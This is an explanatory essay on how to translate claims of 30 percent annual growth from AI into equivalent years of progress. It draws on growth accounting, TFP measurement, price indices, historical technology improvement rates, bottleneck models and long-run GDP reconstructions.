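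Proportions mislead when the base is tiny. A technology that goes from ten users to 10,000 has the same log growth as one that goes from a million to a billion, but only the second has changed how the world lives. Proportions also don't show how much has to be built. A country that goes from 100 power stations to 200 has to build 100 of them, ten times as many as when it went from 10 to 20. For questions about materials, energy, pollution or the number of people a technology reaches, one needs amounts.

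Amounts are misleading as evidence that progress is speeding up, because steady percentage growth always looks like acceleration when measured in amounts. If a claim doesn't explain its method, a reader can test it by asking how many years of progress it would count in a century of growth at the usual percentage rate. If the answer is 100, the claim uses proportions. If it is several hundred, the claim uses amounts, and part of the predicted acceleration would have happened anyway.

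## Choose what is growing: output, income per person or productivity

At the baselines used so far, fitting a century of growth into a decade takes annual growth of 34 percent in gross world product (GWP) or 22 percent in frontier income per person. Total factor productivity (TFP) usually grows more slowly, so the required rate is only 13 percent with the 1.25 percent baseline in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

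| Quantity | Baseline rate | Growth factor, 100 years at baseline | Annual rate for a century in a decade | Equivalent years in a decade at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWP | 3% | 19.2 | 34.4% | 89 |
| Frontier income per person | 2% | 7.2 | 21.9% | 132 |
| TFP | 1.25% | 3.5 | 13.2% | 211 |

Growth of 34 percent a year in GWP is too demanding a test of technological progress. Ordinary GWP growth includes roughly 1 percent a year of population growth, and ten times that would nearly triple the population in a decade. If the population keeps growing by 1 percent a year, GWP growth of 23 percent is enough to fit a century of growth in income per person into a decade. A decade of 30 percent GWP growth then contains 127 years of growth in income per person, at a 2 percent baseline, but only 89 years of growth in total output.

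### How growth accounting works

Economists use growth accounting to separate the effect of more machines from that of better technology. It starts from an equation for output:

Y = A × Kᵅ × L¹⁻ᵅ

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is TFP and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Taking logarithms gives

output growth = TFP growth + α × capital growth + (1 − α) × labour growth

This is exact when all the rates are continuous. Each input's weight is its share of what producers pay for all their inputs. If 40 percent goes to capital, economists assume that 1 percent more capital raises output by 0.4 percent. That assumption is right if businesses buy each input until a little more would only just pay for itself, and less accurate where a few firms dominate a market. Because the weights add up to 1, an economy that doubles both its capital and its labour doubles its output without any change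 in TFP.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives figures for American private business outside farming. In 2025 output grew by 2.6 percent, capital by 2.7 percent and labour by 1.1 percent. Capital's weight, inferred from the Bureau's figures, is about three-eighths, so capital contributed 1.0 percentage point to output growth and labour 0.7. That leaves 0.9 points for TFP, though the Bureau, working from unrounded figures, reports 0.8.

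Because better technology makes more machines worth buying, capital grows about as fast as output in the long run. With a capital weight of three-eighths, TFP growth of 1.25 percent a year then supports growth of 1.25 / 0.625, or 2 percent, in output per worker. The 13 percent threshold for TFP and the 22 percent threshold for income per person therefore correspond to the same technological speed-up if investment keeps pace, which it might not in a boom that lasts only ten years.

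### What TFP contains besides technology

The Bureau calculates TFP by dividing an index of output by an index of inputs, and economists call the result a residual. The Bureau weights hours of work by what people of each age, education and sex earn, so an hour from an experienced graduate counts for more than an hour from a teenager. It also combines 90 types of asset according to what they would cost to rent. The Bureau says the residual still mixes technological change with efficiency improvements, returns to scale and shifts of resources between uses.

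From year to year, TFP also depends on how intensively businesses use their staff and machines. A half-idle factory still has all its machines, so its output falls while its measured capital doesn't. The Bureau's series, republished in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, shows TFP rising by 3.9 percent in 2021 and falling by 1.1 percent in 2022. At a baseline of 1.25 percent a year, those figures would imply about three years of technological progress in 2021 and the loss of almost a year's progress in 2022, even though no technology had been lost.

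The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* adjusts TFP for changes in workers' effort and in the hours machines run. Over the year to mid-2026, unadjusted TFP grew by 1.1 percent but adjusted TFP fell by 0.42 percent. Technology presumably didn't get worse, so even the adjusted figure must contain a lot of noise. One year's TFP growth is therefore poor evidence of whether AI has sped up technology.

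These swings mostly cancel out over decades, but other influences accumulate. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) attributes about a quarter of recent American growth to human capital (education and skill). If statisticians measure labour only in hours, that contribution is counted in TFP. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) covered more sectors and measured the quality of labour better than earlier studies, and its estimates of American TFP growth between 1899 and 1941 are lower.

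Charles Jones also lists declining misallocation as a source of growth. When law firms stop turning away talented women, output rises with the same hours and equipment and no new inventions. Jones's rough estimate is that declining misallocation accounts for 0.3 of the 1.3 percentage points that TFP has added to American growth each year since the 1950s. According to Equitable Growth's *The pace of productivity growth and misallocation in the United States*, he calls the part of TFP that isn't knowledge "M", which could stand for misallocation or for "measure of our ignorance".

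The TFP baseline is therefore much less certain than the 2 percent for income per person. The Bureau's series grew by 0.9 percent a year from 1987 to 2025, ranging from 1.3 percent in 2000–07 to 0.6 percent in 2007–19. FRED's *Total Factor Productivity at Constant National Prices for United States*, an index for the whole country, rose from 0.636 in 1954 to 0.993 in 2023, or 0.65 percent a year. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) uses a much higher 1.61 percent for the growth of ideas, partly because it credits ideas with the extra capital that they make worth buying. Across these baselines, the annual rate needed to fit a century of TFP growth into a decade ranges from about 7 to 17 percent.

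TFP growth has varied a lot over time. *Long-run TFP Growth* (Cette, Fernald and Mojon, 2020) covers the United States, the euro area, Britain and Japan from 1890 to 2015. It finds two big waves of productivity growth, from electrification and from information technology, followed by a slowdown that changes in the quality of inputs leave mostly unexplained. *Productivity slowdown* (Boppart and Li) reports that growth accounting puts most of America's slowdown since 2004 in the residual too. Invention may not have slowed by the same amount, since the residual contains much else.

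### More machines or better technology

*GDP per capita and TFP in advanced countries* (Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, 2017) found that total factor productivity (TFP) was the main driver of changes in GDP during the twentieth century. If AI can do people's work, GDP may grow very fast without the very fast technological progress that this history would lead us to expect.

Suppose that output grows at a continuous rate of 30 percent a year (35 percent with annual compounding), while machines and AI workers both multiply at a continuous 25 percent. Once AI workers make up nearly all of the workforce, inputs contribute 25 percentage points of the growth, whatever the weights on machines and workers, and TFP contributes the other 5. In a decade, output grows twentyfold, inputs grow twelvefold and TFP rises by 65 percent. If the baseline is continuous TFP growth of 1.25 percent a year, the decade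 contains 5 × 10 / 1.25 = 40 years of technological progress. Attributing all the output growth to technology would give 240 years.

| Growth of combined inputs | TFP growth | Years of technological progress in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 240 |
| 10% | 20% | 160 |
| 20% | 10% | 80 |
| 25% | 5% | 40 |
| 28.5% | 1.5% | 12 |
| 30% | 0% | 0 |

*Continuous rates, with output growing by 30 percent a year.*

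Inputs can't grow this fast today because machines need people to work with them. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews what economic models predict if machines could do all the work. In the simplest case, growth depends on how many machines a machine can build in a year and how much of the output people reinvest. If a machine produces the equivalent of half a machine in a year, and owners reinvest 60 percent of that output, the stock of machines grows by 30 percent a year, ignoring wear and tear. Output soon grows at nearly the same rate, without any new technology.

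Trammell and Korinek also consider an economy that needs some fixed resource, such as land. If land has a weight of 5 percent, machines have nearly all the rest, and machines and output both grow by 30 percent a year, then machines contribute 28.5 percentage points of that growth. TFP has to grow by only 1.5 percent a year, close to its ordinary rate. A decade of 30 percent growth would then contain 12 years of technological progress at the ordinary rate.

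*Explosive growth from AI automation* estimates what growth with fixed technology would require. It assumes that hardware able to do as much calculation as a human brain costs about $15,000, and that AI software uses it as efficiently as a brain would. An economy that invested about 20 percent of its output, as Western countries have often done, could then grow by more than 30 percent a year. This result depends mostly on the software assumption. Inventing such software would be an enormous technological advance, but if it happened before the boom, TFP growth during the boom wouldn't include it.

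More machines and better technology also lead to different futures. Charles Jones points out that giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, while a million people can use the same spreadsheet program once somebody has written it. A boom based on more machines could still transform the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of an economy that makes a thousand times as many nuclear warheads as exist today. But those warheads would use existing technology, and anyone who expected the boom to bring 240 years of inventions would be badly wrong.

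Outdated weights are one way growth accounting can go wrong in a boom like this. Statisticians would probably count AI systems as capital, and capital's share of income would rise as they replaced workers. If machines had a true weight of 95 percent and grew by 30 percent a year, a statistician who still used three-eighths would attribute 11 points of growth to them instead of 28.5. The missing 17 points would be counted as TFP growth, which over a decade would add about 140 years' worth of technological progress that had not happened. The Bureau limits this error by updating the weights every year.

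Counting AI workers is harder, because a company can double its AI workforce either by buying twice as many chips or by improving the software until each chip does twice as much work. Better software is technological progress, but the accounts record it as labour growth if they count AI systems by how many people's work they do. In the conservative scenario of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI research effort grows fivefold each year because computing power doubles and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient, so better algorithms account for more than half of the log growth. If software accounted for the same share of the growth in AI workers in the example above, and labour had a weight of five-eighths, moving the software gains from labour to technology would raise the decade's technological progress from 40 years' worth to about 110.

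### Catch-up growth

When poor countries catch up, their TFP rises as well as their output, so a conversion that uses world TFP instead of GWP still includes catch-up growth. Only figures for a frontier economy exclude it.

Catch-up growth could be very large. Davidson argued that giving everyone the consumption of today's rich would raise average income a hundredfold without requiring much new physical infrastructure, and that matching people who consume $10 million or $100 million a year would raise it a thousandfold or more. The infrastructure claim is sound if it means that few new kinds of infrastructure would be needed. But large houses and frequent flights for eight billion people would take a huge amount of building, and some of what rich people buy, such as beachfront land, can't be supplied to everyone.

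Benjamin Jones replied that this was a different subject. Jones had assumed Davidson's 30 percent referred to growth in the United States and other advanced countries, because research on AI and growth is about the technological frontier. Average American income is already about 100 times that of the poorest countries, whose people can't make full use of technology that has existed for decades. Economists usually blame the gap on weak property rights, corruption and conflict, and Jones had seen no argument that AI would solve these problems. Davidson answered that differences in skill explain part of the gap, and that AI could supply skill directly. Skilled people who move to poor countries typically earn nearly as much there as in rich ones, which suggests skill is scarce and valuable even where institutions are bad.

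The historical record mostly supports Jones. Banque de France (2015), in a study of 13 industrialised countries since 1890, notes that copying is cheaper than innovating but that poor institutions often stop countries from catching up, or even reverse their progress. Growth of 30 percent would be unprecedented even for a developing country catching up rapidly, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*. But no country has ever had an almost unlimited supply of cheap expert labour, so the past is weak evidence against Davidson's scenario.

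If catch-up growth did happen this fast, it could account for most of a decade of 30 percent growth. If frontier income were eight times the world average, bringing everyone up to the frontier would supply eight years of growth at 30 percent, even if the frontier did not grow. The growth rate to convert is therefore the frontier economy's own. If world income per person grew by 30 percent a year but American income per person grew by only 10 percent, the decade would contain 48 years of frontier progress at a 2 percent baseline, rather than 132.

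### Output that AI systems consume

Human GDP leaves out most of what AI systems use up, and Korinek thought it could even fall during an AI boom if those systems bid up the price of energy and other scarce resources.

Counting what AI systems consume could greatly change a conversion. In a hypothetical economy, human output starts at 100 and grows by 3 percent a year, while AI systems use goods worth 10 for their own purposes and double that amount every year. After a decade, human output is 134, which is ten equivalent years at a 3 percent baseline. The combined total has grown from 110 to 10,374, which is 154 equivalent years at the same baseline.

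Human output is the better measure of how well people live. The combined total includes activity that human output leaves out, but it isn't a good measure of technology either, because a growing population of AI systems raises it just as a growing human population raises GWP. To measure technology, one would still have to subtract the growth in machines and workers.

Even if AI systems don't count as consumers, output and human consumption can grow at very different rates. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can replace people in making machines but not consumer goods. If capital has a weight of one third in making consumer goods, and the number of machines grows at a continuous rate of 30 percent a year, consumption grows by only 10 percent a year.

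### Price indices and new goods

Statisticians use a price index to remove inflation from growth figures. When some prices fall much faster than others, the choice of index can matter as much as the choice of baseline.

Suppose an economy initially spends 90 percent of its money on food and 10 percent on computing. Food output then rises from 90 to 100 at an unchanged price. Computing output rises a hundredfold and its price falls by 99 percent, so spending on computing stays the same. Total output grows elevenfold when valued at the original prices, but by only 22 percent at the final prices, because the extra computing is worth little at its new price. At a 3 percent baseline, these increases equal 81 and 7 years of growth.

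A chained index compares each year with the next, using weights from those two years, and multiplies the results. In this example it gives growth of about 70 percent, or 18 equivalent years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses chained indices for output, which is sensible because no single year's prices suit the whole period.

Improvements in quality are harder to handle. If a new laptop costs 10 percent more than last year's and is 20 percent better, its price adjusted for quality has fallen by about 8 percent. To estimate that 20 percent, statisticians can work out what buyers pay for features such as memory, or compare the prices of old and new models while shops sell both. Mistakes can add up over many years, as in the classic case of the price of light.

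A completely new product usually enters the index after it has been on sale for a while, so the index records its later price changes but not the benefit of being able to buy it at all. In theory, statisticians could treat the product's arrival as a fall from the price at which nobody would have bought it, but they would have to estimate demand at prices nobody has ever paid. *Explosive growth from AI automation* defines output as what statistical agencies would measure if they included new products and collected data often enough. At ten times the usual pace of change, agencies would need to work much faster to meet that standard.

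New goods are a serious problem for comparisons across a century. Growth of 2 percent a year makes income 7.2 times as high after 100 years, yet no amount of money could have bought an MRI scan in 1926. A chained index links 1926 to 2026 through a hundred comparisons between neighbouring years, which have most of their products in common. But few products were on sale in both 1926 and 2026, so the index can't show that an American in 1926 with 7.2 times that year's average income was as well off as an average American is now.

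These errors distort a conversion unless they rise in proportion to the growth rate. Suppose that frontier income has really grown by 2.5 percent a year instead of the measured 2, so that statisticians have missed a fifth of the growth. If they also missed about a fifth in a boom, the errors would cancel, and a decade of measured 30 percent annual growth would still equal 132 years of progress at the frontier rate. If they missed only half a percentage point, as they might when most of the growth came from additional copies of existing machines, the decade would equal 108 years. If many new products appeared, statisticians could miss much more than a fifth, and the decade would then equal more than 132 years.

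## Compare the rate with the record of particular technologies

Growth of 30 percent a year would be new for the world economy, but some technologies have improved faster than that for decades. According to Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. Over 50 years, that is growth of about 45 percent a year. If a year of progress means 2 percent growth, the baseline for American income per person, then transistor growth has packed 186 years of progress into every decade since the 1970s. Income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year, so measured by income, each decade brought ten years of progress.

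### How to measure a technology's rate of improvement

The usual method is to take the best value of a measure of performance or cost at many dates and plot the logarithms of those values against time. Steady percentage improvement makes a straight line whose slope is the continuous rate. The engineer John Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, did this for the mechanical clock, using the number of days a clock could run before it was off by a second. That number roughly doubled every 30 years between 1400 and 1920, which is 2.2 percent a year.

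Fitting a line to all the values is safer than comparing two of them. In Lienhard's data, a clock from 1758 took 9.8 days to drift by one second, but the Greenwich Observatory's clock from 1850 took only 6.7. Anyone who had only those two figures would conclude that clocks became less accurate between 1758 and 1850.

The choice of measure can change the calculated rate severalfold. Between 1860 and 1908, the lowest temperature that refrigeration could reach fell from 233 degrees above absolute zero to about 4. Measured in degrees below room temperature, refrigeration improved by 3 percent a year. Dividing the earlier absolute temperature by the later one gives 9 percent a year. Lienhard's preferred measure, which is based on the reciprocal of absolute temperature and can rise without limit, gives 12 percent.

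Rates for computing differ even more. Lienhard's measure, which combined the number of bits with the speed of addition, rose by about 150 percent a year from 1945 to 1970. *Past Automation and Future A.I*, by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), puts TFP growth in American computer and electronics manufacturing at 12.8 percent a year from 1987 to 2017. The two figures cover different periods, and Lienhard's measures what a machine can do, while TFP measures how much an industry produces from its labour and capital.

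The annual rate of change in cost depends on whether it is measured as cost per calculation or calculations per dollar. If the cost of a calculation falls by 30 percent a year, the number of calculations per dollar rises by 43 percent. If calculations per dollar rise by 30 percent, the cost of each falls by only 23 percent.

The best measure is usually whatever the buyer wants from the product. People buy lamps and electricity to get light, so Nordhaus priced the light itself and found that it had become cheaper much faster than official price indices showed. By Lienhard's figures, the light that electric lamps gave per watt rose 6.4-fold every 30 years between 1880 and 1960. A price index that tracked the price of electricity but ignored the better lamps would, after 30 years, overstate the running cost of a given amount of light by a factor of 6.4.

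Selection inflates many published rates, because people tend to measure successful technologies while they were succeeding. Lienhard included only improvements that engineers were strongly motivated to make, and stopped measuring a technology once it neared physical limits or something else replaced it. For steam power, the measured period was 1742 to 1850, when thermal efficiency (the share of the fuel's heat that becomes useful work) rose by 3.1 percent a year. If that trend had continued to 1912, steam plants would have been more than 100 percent efficient, which is impossible. A 1912 turbine reached 25 percent, so the average rate from 1742 to 1912 was only 2.2 percent a year.

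### How common 30 percent is

Lienhard expressed each rate as the improvement over 30 years, the length of an engineer's career. The table converts 11 of Lienhard's 14 examples to annual rates.

| Technology | Measure | Period | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land transport | Speed | 1803–1965 | 2.1% |
| Mechanical clocks | Accuracy | 1400–1920 | 2.2% |
| Steam power | Thermal efficiency | 1742–1850 | 3.1% |
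| Electric lamps | Light per watt | 1880–1960 | 6.4% |
| Air transport | Speed | 1884–1967 | 8.0% |
| Refrigeration | Coldness | 1860–1936 | 11% |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets | Maximum height | 1926–57 | 25% |
| Radio | Broadcast frequency | 1896–1960 | 39% |
| Particle accelerators | Particle energy | 1930–60 | 47% |
| Integrated circuits | Components per circuit | 1959–76 | 104% |
| Computers | Bits and speed of addition | 1945–70 | 151% |

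Only four of the fourteen technologies improved by more than 30 percent a year, all in electronics or particle physics. The technologies that began before the 1830s improved by 2 or 3 percent a year. After that, the later a technology began, the faster it usually improved. Lienhard took this as evidence that advances in technology had started to speed up further advances.

Established technologies, however, kept improving at their original rate. Land vehicles gained speed no faster after the 1830s than before. Progress accelerated because people invented technologies that improved faster than the old ones. If the same pattern held in a boom, most of the speed-up would have to come from technologies that don't exist yet.

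Lienhard's fitted curve implied that a device invented in 1979 would improve by about 350 percent a year, which now looks much too high. The two most recent technologies in the data were computers and integrated circuits, so the curve may reflect how unusually fast electronics improved rather than a general tendency for later inventions to improve faster.

Direct measurements of improvement rates covered only 30 modern technologies, which account for less than 15 percent of American patents, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) sorted nearly all American patents into 1,757 domains, each made up of inventions that perform the same function using the same scientific principles. They calculated how central each domain's patents are in the network of citations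 between patents, then used the link between centrality and measured improvement in the 30 technologies to estimate a rate for every domain.

The estimated rates of improvement average 19 percent a year and range from 2 percent, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 216 percent, for a type of information-exchange system. About 83 percent of the domains improve by less than 25 percent a year, so at most about one in six exceeds 30 percent. The domains that improve faster than computer chips mostly involve software and algorithms. The highest estimates are the hardest to check because researchers have rarely measured software performance directly.

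The 19 percent average suggests a baseline for judging a single technology. If 19 percent is ordinary, ten years at 30 percent contain 15 years of ordinary progress for that technology. Using the 2 percent baseline for income would give 132 years. The average isn't an estimate of economic growth, because it gives hair removal as much weight as any other domain, however little people spend on it, and hardly includes work that seldom produces patents, such as nursing.

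### Why the economy grew by only 2 percent

If people spend 3 percent of their money on computing and the amount of computing they get rises by 30 percent in a year, that adds about 0.9 percent to total output. How much computing adds the following year depends on its share of spending, which tends to fall when the price drops faster than purchases rise. This is an example of Baumol's effect, or Baumol's cost disease, in which the fastest-improving parts of the economy take a shrinking share of spending and the slow-improving parts come to dominate.

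Jones and Tonetti show that the share of American business income going to computers reached 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously.

Farming, the industry that uses the combine harvester in Benjamin Jones's example, has shrunk from half of GDP to about 2 percent. When it was half of GDP, a 10 percent rise in farm productivity added about 5 percent to output. The same rise now adds 0.2 percent, so engineers would have to improve farming 25 times as much to have the same effect on GDP as their predecessors.

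How quickly the share falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much people switch to something when its relative price falls. If the elasticity is 1, purchases rise just enough to keep the share constant. If it is below 1, the share falls with the price. If it is 0, people use things in fixed proportions, as they do bicycle frames and wheels.

Suppose that people initially spend 10 percent of their money on computing, that computing grows by 30 percent a year and everything else by 1 percent, and that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. Output grows by 3.3 percent in the first year. Ten years later, computing is still growing by 30 percent a year, but its share of spending has fallen below 1 percent and output is growing by only 1.2 percent.

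Some slow parts of the economy can't be sped up just by adding machines. Benjamin Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which would replace drivers but wouldn't get anyone across town faster. Adding more cars might make traffic worse. A large improvement would require inventing a new way to travel.

The 2 percent baseline already includes fast-improving technologies. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that electrification, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet apparently left America's long-run growth rate unchanged. The economy may have needed inventions like these just to keep growing at 2 percent. If so, one more technology that improves by 30 percent a year would be normal for a decade of 2 percent growth.

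### The bottleneck calculation

Slow tasks limit total output even if technology makes other tasks infinitely productive. Benjamin Jones calculated that if AI did half of the economy's tasks with infinite productivity, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson replied that it would rise fourfold. Each used the elasticity he considered standard.

Economists usually combine two groups of tasks with an equation of this form:

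Yʳ = s × Fʳ + (1 − s) × Rʳ, where r = (σ − 1) / σ

Y is total output, F is the output of the automated tasks and R is the output of the rest, each set to 1 at the start. The automated tasks initially account for a share s of spending, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is below 1, r is negative, so Fʳ shrinks towards zero as F grows. Once F is infinite, only the slow tasks are left in the equation, and output has grown by

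growth factor = [1 / (1 − s)]ᵏ, where k = σ / (1 − σ)

Davidson used an elasticity of 2/3, which makes k equal to 2. With half of all tasks automated, the growth factor is then 2², or 4. Benjamin Jones's growth factor of 1.5 requires a k of 0.585, which implies an elasticity of about 0.37. At the baseline rate of 2 percent a year, an economy would take 70 years to reach Davidson's ceiling of 4 and about 20 years to reach Jones's ceiling of 1.5. At 30 percent a year, it would reach Davidson's in a little over five years and Jones's in about 18 months.

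The table gives the growth factor for other cases, with equivalent years at a 2 percent baseline in brackets.

| Share made infinitely productive | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.37 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 (0.4) | 1.01 (0.6) | 1.02 (1) | 1.04 (2) |
| One third | 1.19 (9) | 1.27 (12) | 1.50 (20) | 2.25 (41) |
| Half | 1.35 (15) | 1.50 (20) | 2.00 (35) | 4.00 (70) |
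| 95% | 3.6 (65) | 5.8 (88) | 20 (151) | 400 (303) |

The 2 percent row corresponds to software, which makes up about that share of American GDP. The one-third row corresponds to all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti estimate at half of labour's two-thirds share. With their elasticity of 0.3, they report a gain of 18 percent, though the formula gives a figure closer to 19. Conversable Economist attributes a gain of 19 percent to replacing half of all economic inputs, but by this formula, replacing half would give 35 percent.

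Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 because it was the average in a survey of published estimates of substitution between capital and labour. More recent estimates are 0.4 to 0.5 in one study and 0.5 to 0.7 in another. Jones and Tonetti argue that all of these are upper limits for substitution between tasks, because the estimates also reflect businesses shifting tasks from people to machines. That favours the lower ceiling, and Davidson's 2/3 is near the top of the range. But the estimates come from ordinary changes in prices and wages, and nobody knows whether they would hold if the price of half of everything fell to zero.

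Both ceilings also assume that the output of the slow tasks stays the same. If machines did half of the work at no cost, the people and equipment that used to do it would be available for the other half. If all of them could move and were just as productive there, the output of the slow tasks would double. The two ceilings would then double too, from 1.5 and 4 to 3 and 8, or about 55 and 105 equivalent years. A tax lawyer would need time to retrain as an electrician, so the real gain would probably be somewhere between nothing and a doubling.

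Davidson also answered that a growing population of AIs might move into new areas that people still value. They might direct robots on building sites or research life extension, and people might pay a great deal to live for a thousand years. In the formula, this raises the automated share. With an elasticity of 0.37, increasing that share from 50 to 95 percent of the economy raises the ceiling from 1.5 to 5.8. Once AI is very good at some tasks, further growth depends much more on how many other tasks it can take over than on how much better it gets at the first ones.

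### Weak links in past and future growth

Jones and Tonetti call the slow tasks "weak links" and find that American growth since 1950 has depended on removing them. They estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and about four fifths in 2023. Over that period, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

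They also calculated what would have happened if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while existing machines kept improving at their actual rate. At least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at the same third of tasks, and Baumol's effect would have cut the share of income going to those tasks almost to nothing.

The weak point is the estimate of how many tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge when businesses automated them. If automation went half as fast as they estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

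In a simulation of future growth, automation also speeds up research, which leads to better machines and more automation. If automation follows the historical pattern of private business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and a decade at that rate contains as much growth as 12 or 13 years at a 2 percent baseline. If the whole economy automates like the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, so the decade in between contains as much growth as a little under 40 baseline years. In that scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

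These numbers are preliminary. Under the historical pattern, the March 2026 version puts incomes in 2060 at 13 percent above their previous trend. The February abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put output 19 percent higher. Charles Jones's May 2026 slides, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, raise the estimate of growth in 2040 under the computer pattern from nearly 10 percent to 13 percent.

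Whether growth explodes in the model depends on how strongly automation feeds back into further automation, which Jones and Tonetti measure with one number. If it is below 1, growth eventually settles at a steady rate, and if it is above 1, growth keeps accelerating. The number is about 2 on the computer pattern and 0.95 on the historical one. Because 0.95 is so close to 1, the steady rate on the historical pattern is 19 percent a year, though the economy takes centuries to approach it.

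By the approximate formula, the feedback reaches the critical level of 1 when businesses automate about 1.75 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. The historical rate, based on the ChatGPT estimates, is 1.7 percent. The evidence therefore can't show whether the economy is above or below the critical level. It is more informative about speed, since even the computer pattern, with feedback at twice the critical level, takes about 40 years to produce an explosion.

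If people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, this permanent weak link eventually holds growth to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. On the historical pattern, though, the path with this limit looks the same as the path to full automation for the next 75 years, so an economist couldn't tell from the growth figures which one the economy was on.

Others expect automation to overcome bottlenecks sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes a recent model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Charles Jones's reasoning but predicts a growth rate of at least 30 percent by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest scenario, because it expects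 automation to happen earlier than Jones does.

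## Estimate historical growth and decide what it is a precedent for

World output has never grown by 30 percent in a year. The historical argument for taking such a rate seriously is that growth has sped up greatly before. In the estimates Davidson used, annual growth rose from 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE to 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900, so the doubling time of output fell from about 2,300 years to 230 and then 23.

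Nobody measured the first two rates at the time. The Romans took censuses, but Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* dates the idea of systematically estimating a nation's income to the seventeenth century at the earliest. Anyone who cites early growth as a precedent is relying on a later reconstruction, so it matters how economists made it.

### Population times income

For early periods, economists estimate population and average income separately. The table multiplies population by average income, using figures from the textbook chapter *The Reality of Economic Growth*, which gives incomes in year-2000 dollars.

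| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person | World output (billions) | Annual growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 5 | $130 | $0.65 | |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | $160 | $8 | 0.06% |
| 1 CE | 170 | $135 | $23 | 0.11% |
| 1000 | 265 | $165 | $44 | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 | $175 | $74 | 0.11% |
| 1800 | 900 | $250 | $225 | 0.37% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | $850 | $1,381 | 1.8% |
| 1950 | 2,515 | $2,030 | $5,105 | 2.6% |
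| 1975 | 4,080 | $4,640 | $18,931 | 5.4% |
| 2000 | 6,120 | $8,175 | $50,031 | 4.0% |

Growth in this series fluctuates between 0.06 and 0.11 percent a year until 1500, then rises in every period until 1975. A conversion therefore depends heavily on which period's growth rate it uses. A decade of 30 percent growth equals 89 years at 3 percent, but about 710 years at the average rate of 1500 to 1800.

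The income column contains very little direct evidence before 1800. The economic historian Brad DeLong inferred early incomes from population growth, using a 1998 method reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014). European settlers in the Americas, who had plenty of land and food, doubled their numbers every generation, which is roughly 2.5 percent a year. World population grew by only 0.07 percent a year between 5000 BCE and 1345, so DeLong concluded that most people must have lived barely above subsistence, the income at which a population just replaces itself. Skeletons support this, since pre-industrial adult men averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 today.

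DeLong put this reasoning into dollars by comparing world population growth with income per person between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, using income estimates by the economist Angus Maddison. An extra percentage point of population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per person. DeLong then applied this relation to earlier centuries. Population growth of 0.07 percent implies an income only about $80 above the level at which population stays constant.

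Maddison preferred to assume growth rates directly. He assumed that from 1500 to 1820, income per person stayed constant in Asia and Africa, rose by 0.1 percent a year in Latin America and eastern Europe, and rose by 0.2 percent a year in western Europe. DeLong also published a version that uses these rates and holds income constant before 1500. DeLong wrote candidly that "we can make data up out of thin air" by reasoning from population growth.

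*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) uses a series that starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people. Each has an income of $400 in 1990 dollars, Maddison's figure for subsistence, so world output starts at $1.6 billion. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* describes a series that uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards and extends them backwards with growth rates from the Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work.

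DeLong's preferred series also multiplies the growth in income since 1800 by four, because about three quarters of what the world now buys didn't exist in 1800. DeLong called this adjustment "somewhat arbitrary". It presumably explains why the table puts ancient incomes at around $130 when Roodman uses $400. Spread over two centuries, a factor of four adds 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, which would raise the modern GWP baseline from 3 to 3.7 percent. A decade of 30 percent growth would then equal 72 years of baseline growth instead of 89, unless statisticians made a similar allowance for new goods during the boom.

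### How the population figures came about

According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), DeLong's series and the Maddison Project are the only long-run estimates close to best practice. Both depend on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) for early population. It was written by Colin McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases, and Richard Jones. McEvedy and Jones wrote of their estimates, "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often."

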